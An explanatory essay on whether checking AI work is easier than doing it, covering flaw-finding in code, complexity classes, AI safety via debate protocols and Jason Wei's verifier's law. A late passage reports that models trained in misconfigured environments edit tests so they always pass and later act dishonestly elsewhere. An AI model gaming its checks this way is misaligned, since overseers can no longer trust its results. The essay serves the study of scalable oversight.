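Another commenter objected that fixing one reported flaw after another never proves that none remain. Suppose the contractor fixes the first `read_page` by rejecting names that begin with `..`. If the pages folder has a subfolder called `archive`, a visitor can still reach the private file with `archive/../../private/keys.txt`. *Testing v. informal reasoning* quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's similar point that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence.

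A reviewer's failure to find a flaw is still some evidence that a program is sound. Suppose 20% of programs have a flaw, and the reviewer finds it 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 programs, the reviewer reports nothing for the 800 sound ones and 20 of the flawed ones, so a program that passes has a 2.4% chance of being flawed. But the 90% rate is for ordinary mistakes. If an adversary knows which flaws the reviewer misses and plants one of those, the chance could be close to the original 20%.

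The objector challenged the author to give an example of a flaw that is hard to confirm even after someone points it out. The author thought the lack of examples was weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to recognise such a flaw. He or she cited the unreliability of juries as a sign that people often cannot follow a correct criticism. A third commenter replied that juries may instead be unreliable because they misunderstand or ignore the legal criteria.

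The objector also proposed looking for evidence by searching for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and settling disputes about software by carrying out the attack. The objector had read some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks quickly once someone explained them. This supports the claim that flaws are easy to confirm once someone points them out, but people wrote the contest programs, and the results don't show how often reviewers would find the tricks unaided.

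### Claims outside NP, and claims nobody can state

If a program runs quickly, the claim that some input of limited length breaks it is in NP, because anyone given that input can check the claim by running the program. The opposite claim, that no such input exists, is in co-NP. Most computer scientists believe that some claims in co-NP have no short proof in any proof system, though nobody has proved this. Other claims seem harder still. One commenter suggested that checking whether a series of actions is the first half of a plan to take over the world resembles a problem in PSPACE, the class of problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

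In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth attributes much of his disagreement with fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano to their different views on how easy checking is. Wentworth gives the example of a desk and chair that put his neck at an awkward angle. He doesn't notice at the time, his neck hurts later, and the cause takes some effort to find. He thinks most products have faults like this that buyers don't know to look for, and he expects the same of alignment research that people delegate to AI.

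Several commenters replied that Wentworth was disputing that checking is *easy*, when the claim at issue was that it is *easier* than doing the work. Testing whether a chair is comfortable, for example, is still easier than building one. Wentworth answered that if safety depends on even one property that is hard to check, people cannot safely delegate the work. The two claims are compatible, because checking a new AI system could take a tenth of the effort of building it and still be too hard for the people who have to do it.

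In the same discussion, one commenter argued that most real problems lie outside NP, such as choosing the best refrigerator by one's own long-term values. Another replied that this is not a problem in the complexity-theory sense, because nobody can state it precisely. Counting the ways to satisfy a list of logical conditions is also thought to lie outside NP, but anyone can write a slow program that does it. A better checking procedure could help with the counting problem, but for the refrigerator someone first has to work out what the buyer values.

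### How debate could help a weak judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a procedure for questions that a judge cannot check directly. Two AI models, Alice and Bob, each give an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. If Alice claims that a program is secure, Bob can win by naming an input that breaks it. Bob's failure to name one is strong evidence that the program is secure, but only if Bob is good enough to find such an input whenever one exists.

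Longer debates can settle harder questions, such as how many primes there are in a large range. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half, and since her numbers must add up to seven, at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong half, and Alice has to divide it again.

| Range | True number of primes | Alice's claim |
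|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 |
| 15–16 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |

The judge only has to check Alice's sums and confirm that 15 is not prime. For the roughly 10³⁰ numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes 100 halvings and one primality test.

Irving and colleagues describe how a judge limited to polynomial-time checks can answer questions in P without help, and questions in NP if a model supplies a witness. Each further exchange between the debaters, Alice and Bob, lets the judge answer questions with another level of moves and replies, from "Alice has a move that works" to "Alice has a move that works whatever Bob replies", and so on. With a polynomial number of turns, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, which contains NP and co-NP.

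The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Bob has to know which half Alice has miscounted, which may require counting the primes himself. The judge must also be right about the final statement, and the debaters must be able to show the relevant facts, so two models cannot usefully debate the result of a coin toss that nobody reveals. For debates in ordinary language, Irving and colleagues also rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

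Experiments give debate some support. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), studies from 2023 and 2024 found that judges were more accurate when two debaters argued for opposing answers than when they heard from a single adviser who was assigned the wrong answer half the time. When the adviser was a person, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

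### What newer debate protocols add

In 2020 Beth Barnes described a serious weakness in debate, the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose Alice gives an argument with a million steps, one of which is false. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the bad step, and a step he picks at random will almost certainly be sound. Alice can then win with a false argument, even though Bob is as capable as she is.

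*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a debate in which Alice divides her claim into smaller ones and Bob gives each a probability of being true, instead of finding the false one. Alice must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. An honest Bob can win against any incorrect argument, but an honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims do not change the conclusion.

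*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again divides her claim into parts, and Bob either picks one to debate further or objects that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of the sound papers on a subject support it.

Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support her claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob has at least about a 26% chance of finding an error if he checks one of the 66 at random, and about a 95% chance if he makes ten independent picks. If Alice instead says that 50 papers support her, an error about just one of them could overturn the conclusion, and a random pick might have only a 2% chance of finding it. Bob can object that the argument is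 too fragile, and Alice then loses.

The *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ, measures this fragility. Bob's chance of picking a false part is at least 1/ρ, and ρ is about 4 when two-thirds of the papers support the claim. If every part divides again in the same way, to a depth of three, his chance of following the error to the bottom level is at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. About 290 runs would then catch a false claim 99% of the time, even though the full argument has 99³, or nearly a million, parts at that level.

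Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a *black box*, meaning that it can obtain people's verdicts but cannot use any information about how they reach them.

The result is of little use for showing that software is secure. If a program is secure only when all of its 1,000 parts are, one false claim about a part overturns the conclusion and ρ is 1,000. Sampling parts is no better than checking them all, and Bob could reject the argument as too sensitive even if the program is secure. The protocol works best for conclusions that rest on plenty of independent evidence.

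*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, in a suitably designed debate, the number of bits the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the input's size, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of bits. Like the theorem from 2018, this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

### The verifier's law

Developers also use checkers to train models, so how easy a task is to check may affect how quickly models learn it. In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. According to this law, the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Wei lists five conditions:

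1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes only a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
4. The check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

Wei reasons that a network learns fastest when it can make many small updates, each based on a clear signal. He predicts that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions, and that its abilities will be uneven because it will improve most on tasks that are easy to check. Developers can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance.

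Some tasks are no easier to check than to do. The sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to compute. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and Wei's example of a diet of "only bison and broccoli" takes a moment to propose but years to test. For software, the law predicts that training will improve models faster at finding security flaws than at certifying that code has none, because an attack works or fails within seconds.

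Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks so far have been easy to check and that models have solved them. But he notes that hard-to-check benchmarks tend not to become popular, so this record is weak evidence of how models would have done on those. The law is also difficult to refute. For example, factoring a very large number meets the first four conditions. If no model ever learns to do it, a defender can argue that the task fails the fifth, because a wrong factor gives no hint of how close it is, or that the task is not solvable in practice.

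Cheating in software training looks like an exception, because the tasks had fast, automatic checks and training still taught the models the wrong thing. Li and colleagues report that models trained in slightly misconfigured environments often edit the tests so that they always pass, instead of solving the problem. They cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which some models went on to behave dishonestly in settings unrelated to programming.

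Wei's fourth condition can account for this, because a test that the model has rewritten no longer tracks the quality of the program. But the same tests might work well for a model that cannot edit them or does not try to. Verifiability therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and can fall as training rewards the model for finding weaknesses in the check. This is close to the LessWrong author's argument about adversaries, except that here the developer's own training creates the pressure to fool the checker.

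Story writing is a better-documented exception in the other direction. It fails Wei's first condition, and a model's judgments of stories are a noisy measure of their quality. Motwani and colleagues still used such judgments to train a small model, and human annotators usually preferred its stories to the original model's. This result does not refute the law, which allows for slow progress on such tasks, but it is evidence against the stronger reading that training works only where checking is easy.
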